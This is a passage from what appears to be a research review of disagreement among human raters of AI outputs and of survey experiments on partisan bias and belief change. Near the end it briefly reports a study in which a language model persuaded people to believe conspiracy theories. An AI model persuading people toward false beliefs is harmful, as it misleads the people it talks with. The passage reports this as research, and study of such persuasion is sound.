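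In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups, for example one about Catholics and one about women. The workers said whether a moderator could fairly delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would say. Each worker judged 20 pairs from the 1,500 that earlier raters had disagreed about most, so the results describe contested content. The table gives odds ratios for accepting unequal treatment. A ratio below 1 means the group of workers named first accepted it less often.

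| Raters compared | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over, against under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents, against Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans, against Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| No high school diploma, against a bachelor's degree | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| High school diploma, against a bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| White, against non-white | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
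| LGBTQ+, against others | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |
| Men, against women | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.97 (not significant) |

Most of these gaps are modest. If 30% of Democrats accepted unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean that about 26% of independents did. Independents accepted unequal treatment less often than supporters of either party, so the gaps don't follow a simple left-to-right order.

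In every comparison, the groups differed less on whether a moderator ought to treat two comments alike than on what the average American thinks about it. Older raters were less willing than younger ones to accept unequal treatment themselves, but more likely to think that the average American would accept it. What the average American thinks is a question of fact, so groups that gave different answers could not all be right. An opinion poll could correct the wrong answers, but it could not settle what a moderator ought to do, which is a question of value.

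### How much of a rating identity explains

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much raters' traits, such as age, gender and, where available, attitudes, account for differences in their ratings. They fitted a regression to each of ten datasets, giving every text its own baseline and using the traits to predict how far each rater would depart from it. The traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance, and 4.5% in the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*. Differences between the texts explained far more, and about 25% to 70% of the variance remained unexplained. By comparison, similar traits explained 72% of the variance in how respondents to a 2012 American survey voted for president.

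Group differences that explain little of the variance in single ratings can still produce a large error in an average. If the 4.5% comes entirely from a split between two equally large groups, the gap between their averages is 2√0.045 = 0.42 standard deviations. In the same dataset, the text and the rater's traits leave 39% of the variance unexplained, which amounts to individual noise of 0.62 standard deviations. Averaging 25 ratings reduces that noise to 0.12. Two panels of 25, one from each group, would therefore differ by more than three times the noise in either panel's mean.

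The published shares also probably understate directional disagreement, because the regressions assume that a trait shifts ratings by the same amount on every text. If conservatives rated anti-Black posts one point lower than liberals did and posts in African American English one point higher, the average shift would be zero in a dataset with equal numbers of each. Politics would then appear to explain nothing in the regression, even though it would predict which way a rating leans on every post.

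Other research suggests that raters' individual habits matter more than the groups they belong to. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including the smaller DICES set, for a total of 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

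Adding the four traits improved the model's predictions a little, and adding the identifying number improved them much more. Adding both worked no better than adding the number alone. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on people whose ratings it had never seen, the traits gave almost no advantage over the text alone. Nearly all the improvement from traits had come from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The traits identified these people individually, so the model could learn their personal habits. For raters with common profiles, there was no consistent gain.

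Lerner and colleagues found that models trained on one group's fairness judgements did not usually predict that group's judgements better than models trained on another group's.

Neither result shows that group offsets are zero. Orlikowski and colleagues used only traits that all five datasets share, which excludes the politics and racial attitudes that mattered in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They also cite an earlier hate speech study by Fleisig and others, in which demographic traits improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse. The answer seems to depend on the content. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, found that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxicity. It also found that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have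 similar meanings.

Personal habits average out only over many people, so if a developer relies on a dozen raters who each rate many items, those habits may skew the results more than the raters' demographics do.

### Disagreement about length, format and unclear prompts

Much disagreement between raters has no obvious connection with their identity. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared each pair of AI answers. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, on 39% of pairs people disagreed about which answer was better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair, they disagreed on 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

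Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the reasons into ten categories. A pair could fall into several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
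| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are rough. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately about the causes of disagreement, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The broad pattern is still clear enough, with over 75% of the disagreements involving matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

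Better evidence could do little to resolve most of these disagreements. A rater can use a search engine to catch a wrong date, but not to decide how long an answer should be. Only the last row consists mainly of problems that fact-checking would solve, and it covers between a seventh and a quarter of the disputed pairs. Evidence might also affect some disputes over safety, where raters may disagree about whether an answer would hurt anyone.

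Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than simple noise. This is a reasonable use of "noise" if the word means carelessness. But they do not relate the preferences to raters' backgrounds, so a preference for short answers could be peculiar to one rater or shared by an age group or profession.

Zhang and colleagues trained some standard reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every individual choice. Both kinds favoured one answer on disputed pairs about as strongly as on pairs that raters agreed about, which makes the raters' differing preferences hard to see. They then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

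### When inconsistent raters lean one way

Developers often try to reduce noise by removing raters who fail a test for carelessness, but those raters may also have something else in common.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not express a stable opinion. They found 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave identical answers to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real opinion, mostly because the content was too trivial to have one about. In another 14, the rater seemed to have made up an opinion on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same reply, in which an AI system declined to take sides on whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role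 model. Xu and Jurgens cite a separate study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

Individual inconsistency does not always cancel out. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Two prompts asked how to find security weaknesses in an app. Of the people who rated both, 22% scored them more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3 out of 100. Two others asked how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. A similar share of raters, 24%, scored them more than 30 points apart, but this time the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not close that gap of 15 points, because the wording moved people in the same direction. (Some may have seen a real difference in the requests, since only the prompt with the higher average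 mentioned ignoring alarms.)

The same team then gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation expected from a random selection of the prompts that person rated. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the consistent half and 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half.

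According to the paper's abstract, filtering moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 is the difference between the two halves' means. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by about 6.6 points. That is still a large shift for a step developers usually think of as cleaning.

The consistent raters were not necessarily right, because the inconsistency score measures variation between different prompts on the same theme, and careful judgement can produce such variation. For example, a rater who gives 90 to a request for self-harm methods and 20 to a request for warning signs looks less consistent than one who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, but may have read the prompts more closely. Raters who treat whole themes as harmful will tend to get low inconsistency scores and high averages, which could explain part of the relationship between the two.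 Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters by this score would improve a reward model.

Race, age, education, income, politics and religion barely predicted how inconsistent raters were. A developer could therefore match a panel to the census and still change its verdicts by filtering out inconsistent raters. Consistency checks also don't detect disagreement between raters who each apply a different standard consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can give a response the same score every time and still disagree with the other.

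### Separating error from group difference

A developer who sees one rater disagree with four others would like to know whether that rater slipped or belongs to a group that sees the item differently. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, describe a statistical model that estimates this from raters' known groups. It assumes that people produce labels as follows:

1. Each group has its own true label for each item.
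2. Each rater has a level of competence, which is the probability that they judge an item properly.
3. A rater who judges an item properly gives their group's label.
4. A rater who does not gives a label at random, according to personal habits such as always clicking the same button.

Fitting the model means finding the group labels and competence levels that make the recorded labels most probable. Suppose four raters from a majority group call a post inoffensive and one from a minority group calls it offensive. All five have a competence of 0.9, meaning they know their group's label 90% of the time and otherwise choose by coin toss, so each gives that label with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If there is only one true label, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 19, and four votes against one give odds of 19³, or about 6,900 to 1, that the post is inoffensive and the fifth rater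 made a mistake. If each group has its own label, the four majority votes provide no evidence about the minority's label, and the fifth vote makes it 95% probable that this label is "offensive". With a competence of 0.5, that probability drops to 75%.

Competence is easier to estimate when a rater has judged many items that others in their group also judged. Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known right answers. The data had 150 raters, split 80–20 between two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one true label per item. A developer who used MACE could mistake good raters with a different view for bad ones.

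Smaller minorities require far more labels per item. With moderate levels of carelessness and disagreement, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy about a minority that made up 30% of raters, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15. Much of the difference comes from items that no minority rater sees. If raters are assigned at random, a 30% minority is absent from about 17% of items when each item gets five labels. A 10% minority is absent from 59% of items with five labels and 21% with 15. Recruiting more people from the small group is cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

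On real data, a classifier trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. There was no significant difference for offensiveness ratings. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about the posts rated for offensiveness did not vary systematically between the demographic groups they used.

NUTMEG's main assumption is that everyone in a group shares one label. A competent person who disagrees with their own group therefore looks careless, a problem that NUTMEG solves between groups but not within them. Because the model treats each group's label as true, it also can't detect a mistake that most of the group makes.

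Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the causes of disagreement with repeated ratings and do not need to know anyone's group. For a numerical rating, their framework amounts to

rating = μ_j + δ_ij + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where i is the rater, j the item and t the occasion. When raters choose between categories, the sum determines the probability of each choice instead. The table explains the terms and the data that would isolate them.

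| Term | Meaning | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| μ_j | The population's shared interpretation of the item | Many raters, plus an independent answer to separate it from β_j |
| β_j | An error that the item's difficulty or ambiguity causes in everyone | An independent answer |
| ρ_i | The rater's general tendency, such as strictness | Many items rated by the same person |
| δ_ij | The rater's lasting interpretation of this item | The same person rating the item again |
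| σ_ijt | A momentary slip | The same person rating the item again |

Suppose a rater gives a joke a 6 for offensiveness when most people give it a 3. If the same rater scores nearly everything three points above average, the difference belongs in ρ. If only this joke gets an unusually high score from them, the difference could belong in δ or σ. A second rating some weeks later would help separate the two, since another 6 would suggest that the rater reads the joke differently from most people, while a 3 would suggest that the first rating was a slip. DICES has one rating per person per conversation, so it could show which raters are strict but could not separate δ from σ.

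Chew and colleagues tried the framework on VariErr, a dataset in which four people judged 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others. When they counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People tended to stand by their own readings of unclear sentences, even when other people disagreed.

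Chew and colleagues also modelled how often each person accepted each other person's labels. The variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 for reviewers' general strictness, and 0.23 for particular pairings of labeller and reviewer. They conclude that the task is better described by individual interpretations than by one shared truth. This conclusion is less firmly supported than they suggest, and the data come from only four people. Their own criterion requires variation between labellers and between pairings to far exceed variation between items, but the variance between items was about four times that between pairings. The largest variance was in strictness, which is a general tendency to approve fewer labels rather than a different reading of any particular sentence.

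The framework also can't show why two people keep agreeing with each other. They may share a value, but Chew and colleagues point out that they may have learned from the same training examples or use the same unreliable rule of thumb. Two camps may form because one is made up of experts and the other of novices. Without an independent answer, we can observe only the sum of μ and β, so we can't detect any shared error.

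### The case for keeping disagreement in the data

Supporters of perspectivist annotation think differing labels can be information about people's views, so they collect and model the labels separately instead of merging them. If 60% of people find a joke acceptable and 40% find it offensive, a majority vote records only "acceptable".

Some researchers preserve disagreement because it makes models more accurate. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that disagreement deserves preserving even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it embodies the variety of human values that AI systems are supposed to serve. (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself.) The paper recommends recruiting raters to match the population a system will affect and publishing every individual rating. Developers who want the average can still calculate it.

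Critics of modelling people by group have good evidence. A label typical of older women may be wrong for most individual older women, and the results in *Beyond Demographics* suggest that predictions based on demographic groups are barely better than predictions that ignore who the rater is. Xu and Jurgens warn of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. Perspectivists can answer that they could instead model individuals, as PluriHarms does, or group people by how they rate, which Ivey and colleagues suggest but have not tested. Modelling individuals avoids stereotyping but works only for people who have already supplied ratings.

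Stopping factual errors from passing as perspectives is harder. Someone who marks down an accurate answer about vaccines because they believe a false rumour is mistaken about a fact, not expressing a value. Xu and colleagues agree that errors should be removed, and define them as labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or misunderstood instructions, but they acknowledge that errors are difficult to tell from real differences in practice. Asking people to review their own labels, as in VariErr, catches slips, but a sincerely mistaken rater will approve the same mistake two months later. The rule also needs to cover ratings with no opinion behind them, such as scores of 10, 50 and 100 for one greeting.

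A system also often has to choose one action. It can't both answer a question about weapons and refuse to. Xu and colleagues respond with the example of a court, which issues a single binding ruling and publishes the dissenting judges' opinions beside it. They also mention an experiment in which a language model helped small groups on opposite sides of political issues find statements they could share. When a request is ambiguous, a model can sometimes avoid the choice by asking what the user meant, though Zhang and colleagues found that automated evaluations tend to penalise models for doing this. These are ways to keep a record of disagreement while acting, but how many dissenters should be enough to change the action still depends on the rule for combining groups.

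### Missing knowledge and different values can look alike

Perspectivists and their critics agree that a gap between groups' ratings should be treated differently if it comes from ignorance than if it comes from values. Rating datasets alone rarely show which is the cause. Suppose a post contains a coded insult, and one group rates its offensiveness at an average of 5.5 on a 7-point scale while another rates it at 3. The second group may not know the code, or its members may understand the insult and think that adults should put up with such language.

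In both cases, the same people would probably give the same scores a month later, and their backgrounds would predict their ratings equally well. Either way, NUTMEG would assign the second group its own true label, and under the framework of Chew and colleagues, the difference would count as the result of lasting interpretations. But explaining the code to everyone would close the gap only in the first case.

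The same doubt applies to real findings. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled posts about gangs differently from academic annotators. The community members may have understood slang that the academics did not, or they may have had different attitudes towards the people who wrote the posts. The education gap that Lerner and colleagues found could exist because people learn something at college that changes their judgement, or because people with different values are more likely to go to college.

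To find out how much of a gap between two groups' ratings comes from missing information, a researcher has to give the information to randomly chosen members of each group and see whether their averages are closer together than those of the members who didn't get it. Comparing raters who already know the relevant facts with raters who don't can't isolate the effect of information, because they usually differ in other ways. Asking raters for their reasons helps when someone writes that they don't recognise a phrase, but it helps less when they are confident about the wrong meaning.

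## Survey experiments on facts and partisan gaps

Psychologists and political scientists have given evidence to opposing groups since the 1970s, mostly on political questions. Early results suggested that partisans who read the same evidence move further apart. In most later experiments, both sides moved towards the evidence and stayed about as far apart as before.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

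*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) reports the death penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues reconstructed. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 undergraduates, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. For each study in turn, students read the result, then the methods and critics' objections, rated the study's quality, and reported how far it had changed their minds. All ratings used a scale from −8 to 8.

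| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Both groups thought more highly of the study that agreed with them (biased assimilation), and both said they ended up more convinced. But they diverged only after reading the details. When students had seen only the results, the study that found deterrence moved supporters up by 1.3 points and opponents up by 0.4, while the other study moved them down by 0.7 and 0.9. The methods and objections may have helped them explain away a result they disliked.

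Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got the same pattern. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.58 points towards it, and opponents reported moving 3.06 points away from it. Guess and Coppock accept these numbers but dispute their interpretation for two reasons.

People often misreport how their own views have changed. A supporter of capital punishment who has just read a study they dislike may say that it strengthened their view simply to restate that view. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarisation on capital punishment when they relied on participants' own reports of change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared answers to the same question before and after the reading has found it. Some individuals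 do become more extreme, which Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call real but infrequent. They distinguish these people from those who start out neutral and arrive at a moderate opinion, a change that earlier work had also counted as polarisation.

The other problem is that every student read the same mixture of evidence. Without a comparison group that read something else, the study can't isolate the mixture's effect.

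Neither criticism refutes biased assimilation, but it matters less than it seems to. A rater can call a study badly done and still shift a little towards its conclusion, so raters' judgments of evidence are a poor guide to how it affects their beliefs.

### Skilled readers on opposite sides

Partisans might misjudge evidence only because they can't follow it and fall back on what they already think. Better reasoning skills should then bring them together. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults, who took a test of numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers) and then interpreted one small table of invented data. For some people the table described a skin cream. For others it described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, as in this version:

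| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the ban is associated with less crime. A reader who notices only that 223 is bigger than 75 or 107 will conclude the opposite. Swapping the column headings reversed the correct answer.

59% of people answered incorrectly. On the skin cream problem, accuracy rose with numeracy, and supporters of the two parties did about equally well. On the gun ban problem, people whose politics favoured the correct answer found it more often than people whose politics favoured the wrong one. That gap was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who had answered seven. When the correct answer suited their politics, accuracy rose with numeracy by 21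 points among conservatives and 32 among liberals. When it didn't, the gains were 3 and 11 points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

Kahan and colleagues call the underlying process identity-protective cognition. One person's mistake about gun control has no effect on crime, but disagreeing with friends and allies can damage that person's standing among them. Numerate people therefore accept the easy wrong answer if it suits their side and do the arithmetic if it doesn't. This selective use of skill is called motivated numeracy.

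In the same data, people of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed the ban increasing crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all persuasions expected such a ban to fail. A comparison between parties would miss this shared source of error.

Later work has supported the partisan gap more than the claim that numeracy widens it. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics influenced people's readings but not that numeracy strengthened this influence. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. The original team has argued that small, unrepresentative samples could explain failures to replicate the numeracy result.

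Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 adults from a panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough, and tested them on five divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control alone, the partisan gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate ones. This was the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. By their count, one independent team had reproduced motivated numeracy, six had failed to, and three had mixed results.

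Some political topics don't produce even the basic partisan gap. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic subjects. Democrats and Republicans interpreted the data about equally well.

A better display might help people who struggle with the table. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, showed 1,000 adults the same numbers either as a table or as two bars of equal length, each divided in proportion to the outcomes. Accuracy was 43% with the table and 56% with the bars. Yu and Opfer expected the bars to reduce political bias and so help more on gun control than on skin cream, but the bars helped equally on both. The clearer display reduced arithmetic errors without reducing whatever political bias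 people had.

### Groups that move in parallel

Guess and Coppock randomly varied which pair of death penalty studies people read, to supply the comparison that the 1979 experiment lacked. The *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports 686 participants. The table gives the average answers implied by the main regression, not adjusted for people's backgrounds. Both questions used a scale from 1 to 7.

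| Studies read | Belief in deterrence: supporters / opponents | Gap | Support for the death penalty: supporters / opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two against deterrence | 4.38 / 2.15 | 2.23 | 5.32 / 1.78 | 3.54 |
| Two inconclusive | 4.76 / 2.20 | 2.56 | 5.63 / 1.76 | 3.87 |
| One on each side | 5.08 / 2.47 | 2.61 | 5.86 / 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Two for deterrence | 5.38 / 3.17 | 2.21 | 5.96 / 2.00 | 3.96 |

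Replacing two unfavourable studies with two favourable ones raised supporters' belief in deterrence by 1.00 point and opponents' by 1.02. The gap between the groups was 2.2 points with either set of studies. It was about the same among people who read mixed evidence (2.61 points) as among those who read inconclusive studies (2.56), although mixed evidence should have driven the groups apart if the 1979 interpretation was right.

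The same evidence had less effect on whether people supported the death penalty, which is partly a question of value. Supporters moved by 0.64 points and opponents by 0.22. Someone who thinks the state should never kill has no reason to change position after learning that executions deter murder.

Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In one, 2,122 people in a nationally representative sample saw invented evidence for or against gun control, about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Most effects were close to zero, but evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 points among people who had favoured them. According to theories of backlash, this evidence should have hardened their support.

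In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with one video on each side, two videos in favour of an increase raised the wage that opponents preferred by $0.60 and the wage that supporters preferred by $1.40. Two videos against an increase lowered these preferred wages by $0.70 and $1.70, respectively. Both groups moved in the same direction, but supporters moved more than twice as far, so the videos in favour widened the gap by $0.80 and the videos against narrowed it by $1.00.

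Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects on supporters, opponents and moderates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* is named for this pattern and revisits the minimum wage experiment along with others. The claim that groups move the same way has stronger support than the claim that they move equally far. Because these effects are averages, a few people could still have moved away from the evidence.

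Other researchers have looked for a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. Guess and Coppock report that Wood and Porter tried 36 versions of the experiment that had made the idea famous and found backfire in one. Vaccines are a better-supported exception. In two experiments, correcting a myth about vaccine safety made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to get one. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, which depends on more than whether they believe the myth.

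When evidence moves two groups' ratings in parallel, both groups can become more accurate without disagreeing any less. Suppose the correct rating of a claim is 8 out of 10, and the two groups rate it 3 and 6. A good source raises both ratings by 1.5 points, to 4.5 and 7.5. The gap is still 3 points, but the groups' errors have fallen from 5 and 2 to 3.5 and 0.5.

For two groups of equal size,

average squared error = (error of the combined average)² + (half the gap)².

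This sum is 3.5² + 1.5² = 14.5 before the evidence and 2² + 1.5² = 6.25 afterwards. All the improvement comes from the first term, the error the groups share. More sources that reduce only this shared error could lower the total to 2.25 at best.

Evidence that moves two groups in the same direction can make both more accurate only if they start on the same side of the truth. If the correct rating is 5 and the groups start at 4 and 6, a source that raises both ratings by one point corrects the first group and moves the second further from the truth. Even accurate evidence can have this effect if people treat it as a reason to give a higher rating, whatever their starting point.

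### Paying for correct answers

Some partisan disagreement disappears even when respondents are given no evidence. Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions such as whether inflation fell under President Reagan. They may believe those answers or just be expressing support for their party.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tried to separate these by paying people for correct answers. In the first of two experiments, described in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), some respondents entered a raffle for a gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances. The second experiment also paid for "don't know" answers, at a fraction of the rate for a correct answer, according to Priceonomics. Small payments reduced the partisan gap by more than half in the first experiment,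 and paying for both correct and "don't know" answers reduced it by about 80% in the second.

The second experiment suggests that many partisans don't know the answer, are aware that they don't, and choose the response that flatters their party when they lose nothing by guessing. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this.

Payment could also work by making people think harder. A rushed respondent may assume that the economy did badly under the other party, but spend another ten seconds remembering the news if a correct answer earns money. The unpaid answer would then be a real but careless belief. Prior, Sood and Khanna compared payment with a simple request for accuracy on questions about the economy. A third possibility is that paid respondents who distrust official statistics report them anyway because they know which answer the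 researcher will count as correct. Payment would then reduce the gap in answers but not in beliefs.

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) extended the method to news headlines. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying participants for accuracy reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because they became more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party. Accuracy fell when the researchers paid participants to pick out headlines that their political allies would like.

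These results complicate any test of whether evidence reduces disagreement. Suppose two groups' ratings are 20 points apart without a bonus and 8 points apart when raters earn one for being right. A researcher who introduces a search engine and a bonus together, and sees the gap fall to 8, might credit the search engine with a 12-point drop that the bonus alone produced. Separating the two effects requires four groups of raters, who get the search engine, the bonus, both, or neither. This kind of bonus can't be used for questions of value, because they have no correct answer to reward.

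### Identity or knowledge

The partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers has two main explanations. People may judge claims in ways that protect their group identity, or they may judge claims by what they already know, which differs between parties because their members follow different news. If the second explanation is right, a Democrat who doubts a story that flatters Republicans may be doing what a careful reader should do, given what they have read before.

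Ordinary surveys can't separate these accounts, because Democrats and Republicans differ in both identity and knowledge. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, created new identities instead. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Americans took a fake personality test that supposedly matched them with Team Spain, Team Greece, or no team. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". Teams were assigned at random, so neither team was likely to know more about its country beforehand.

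In two experiments with 1,411 people in total, participants accepted statements that favoured their team more readily than statements that didn't. Hubeny and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish true statements from false ones and how much it takes to convince them, known as their threshold for accepting a statement. The participants' bias was in this threshold.

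This shows that identity alone can produce a partisan gap, even when people acquired that identity only minutes earlier. It doesn't show how much of the gap between real parties identity explains. Real partisans care far more about their side, which should strengthen the effect, but they also know more about the subject, which limits it.

Evidence about real partisans supports both explanations. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for people's prior beliefs about each policy, the advantage of a politically welcome answer shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of 6 points. But Yu and Opfer found no motivated numeracy when they sorted people by politics, and did find it when they sorted them by prior belief. It appeared for gun control and also for the skin cream, which has no connection to anyone's identity. That analysis was exploratory, however, and people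 read the gun data correctly about as often when it contradicted their beliefs (52%) as when it supported them (50%).

Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023), in *Identity concerns drive belief*, divide the possibilities further. People might prefer news that supports their values, fits stereotypes they already hold, or makes their own party look good and the other look bad. Pereira and colleagues favour the last explanation.

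The two accounts predict different effects of evidence. If groups disagree because they know different things, giving both sides the missing facts should close the gap, provided both trust the source. If they disagree to protect their identities, the gap should remain after both sides have the facts, and it should change with things other than evidence, such as payment or hiding which party a claim helps. It should also appear on only a few subjects. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans don't divide by party over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones.

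Hubeny concludes that getting everyone "on the same page information-wise" won't be enough. But the threshold result implies that evidence can still narrow the partisan gap considerably. Suppose each statement gives a reader an impression of how true it is, and these impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1. True statements score 0.8 higher on average than false ones, and the reader's threshold is 0.4 lower for statements that favour their team. If the two thresholds lie evenly around the midpoint, the reader accepts 73% of true statements that favour the team and 58% of true statements that don't, a gap of 15 points. Now suppose that good evidence raises the difference between true and false statements from 0.8 to 3, while the thresholds stay as far apart as before. The reader then accepts 96% and 90%. The gap falls to about 5 points, even though the reader is just as biased, because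 fewer true statements score between the two thresholds.

Strong evidence would fail in this way only if identity also affected how people read it, as Kahan and colleagues believe, or if people raised their threshold whenever strong evidence came from the other side.

In experiments with AI dialogues, specific evidence weakened firm and unusual beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

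Such dialogues can narrow the gap between believers and everyone else because only believers receive the counterarguments, which are tailored to what each person finds convincing. Guess and Coppock instead gave both sides the same studies, chosen without regard to participants' reasons. A weakness of targeting as a way to correct raters is that someone must first decide which group is wrong. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that when a model argued for theories people were unsure about, it raised belief about as much as arguing against them lowered it.

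## Rating experiments that add searches, context or discussion

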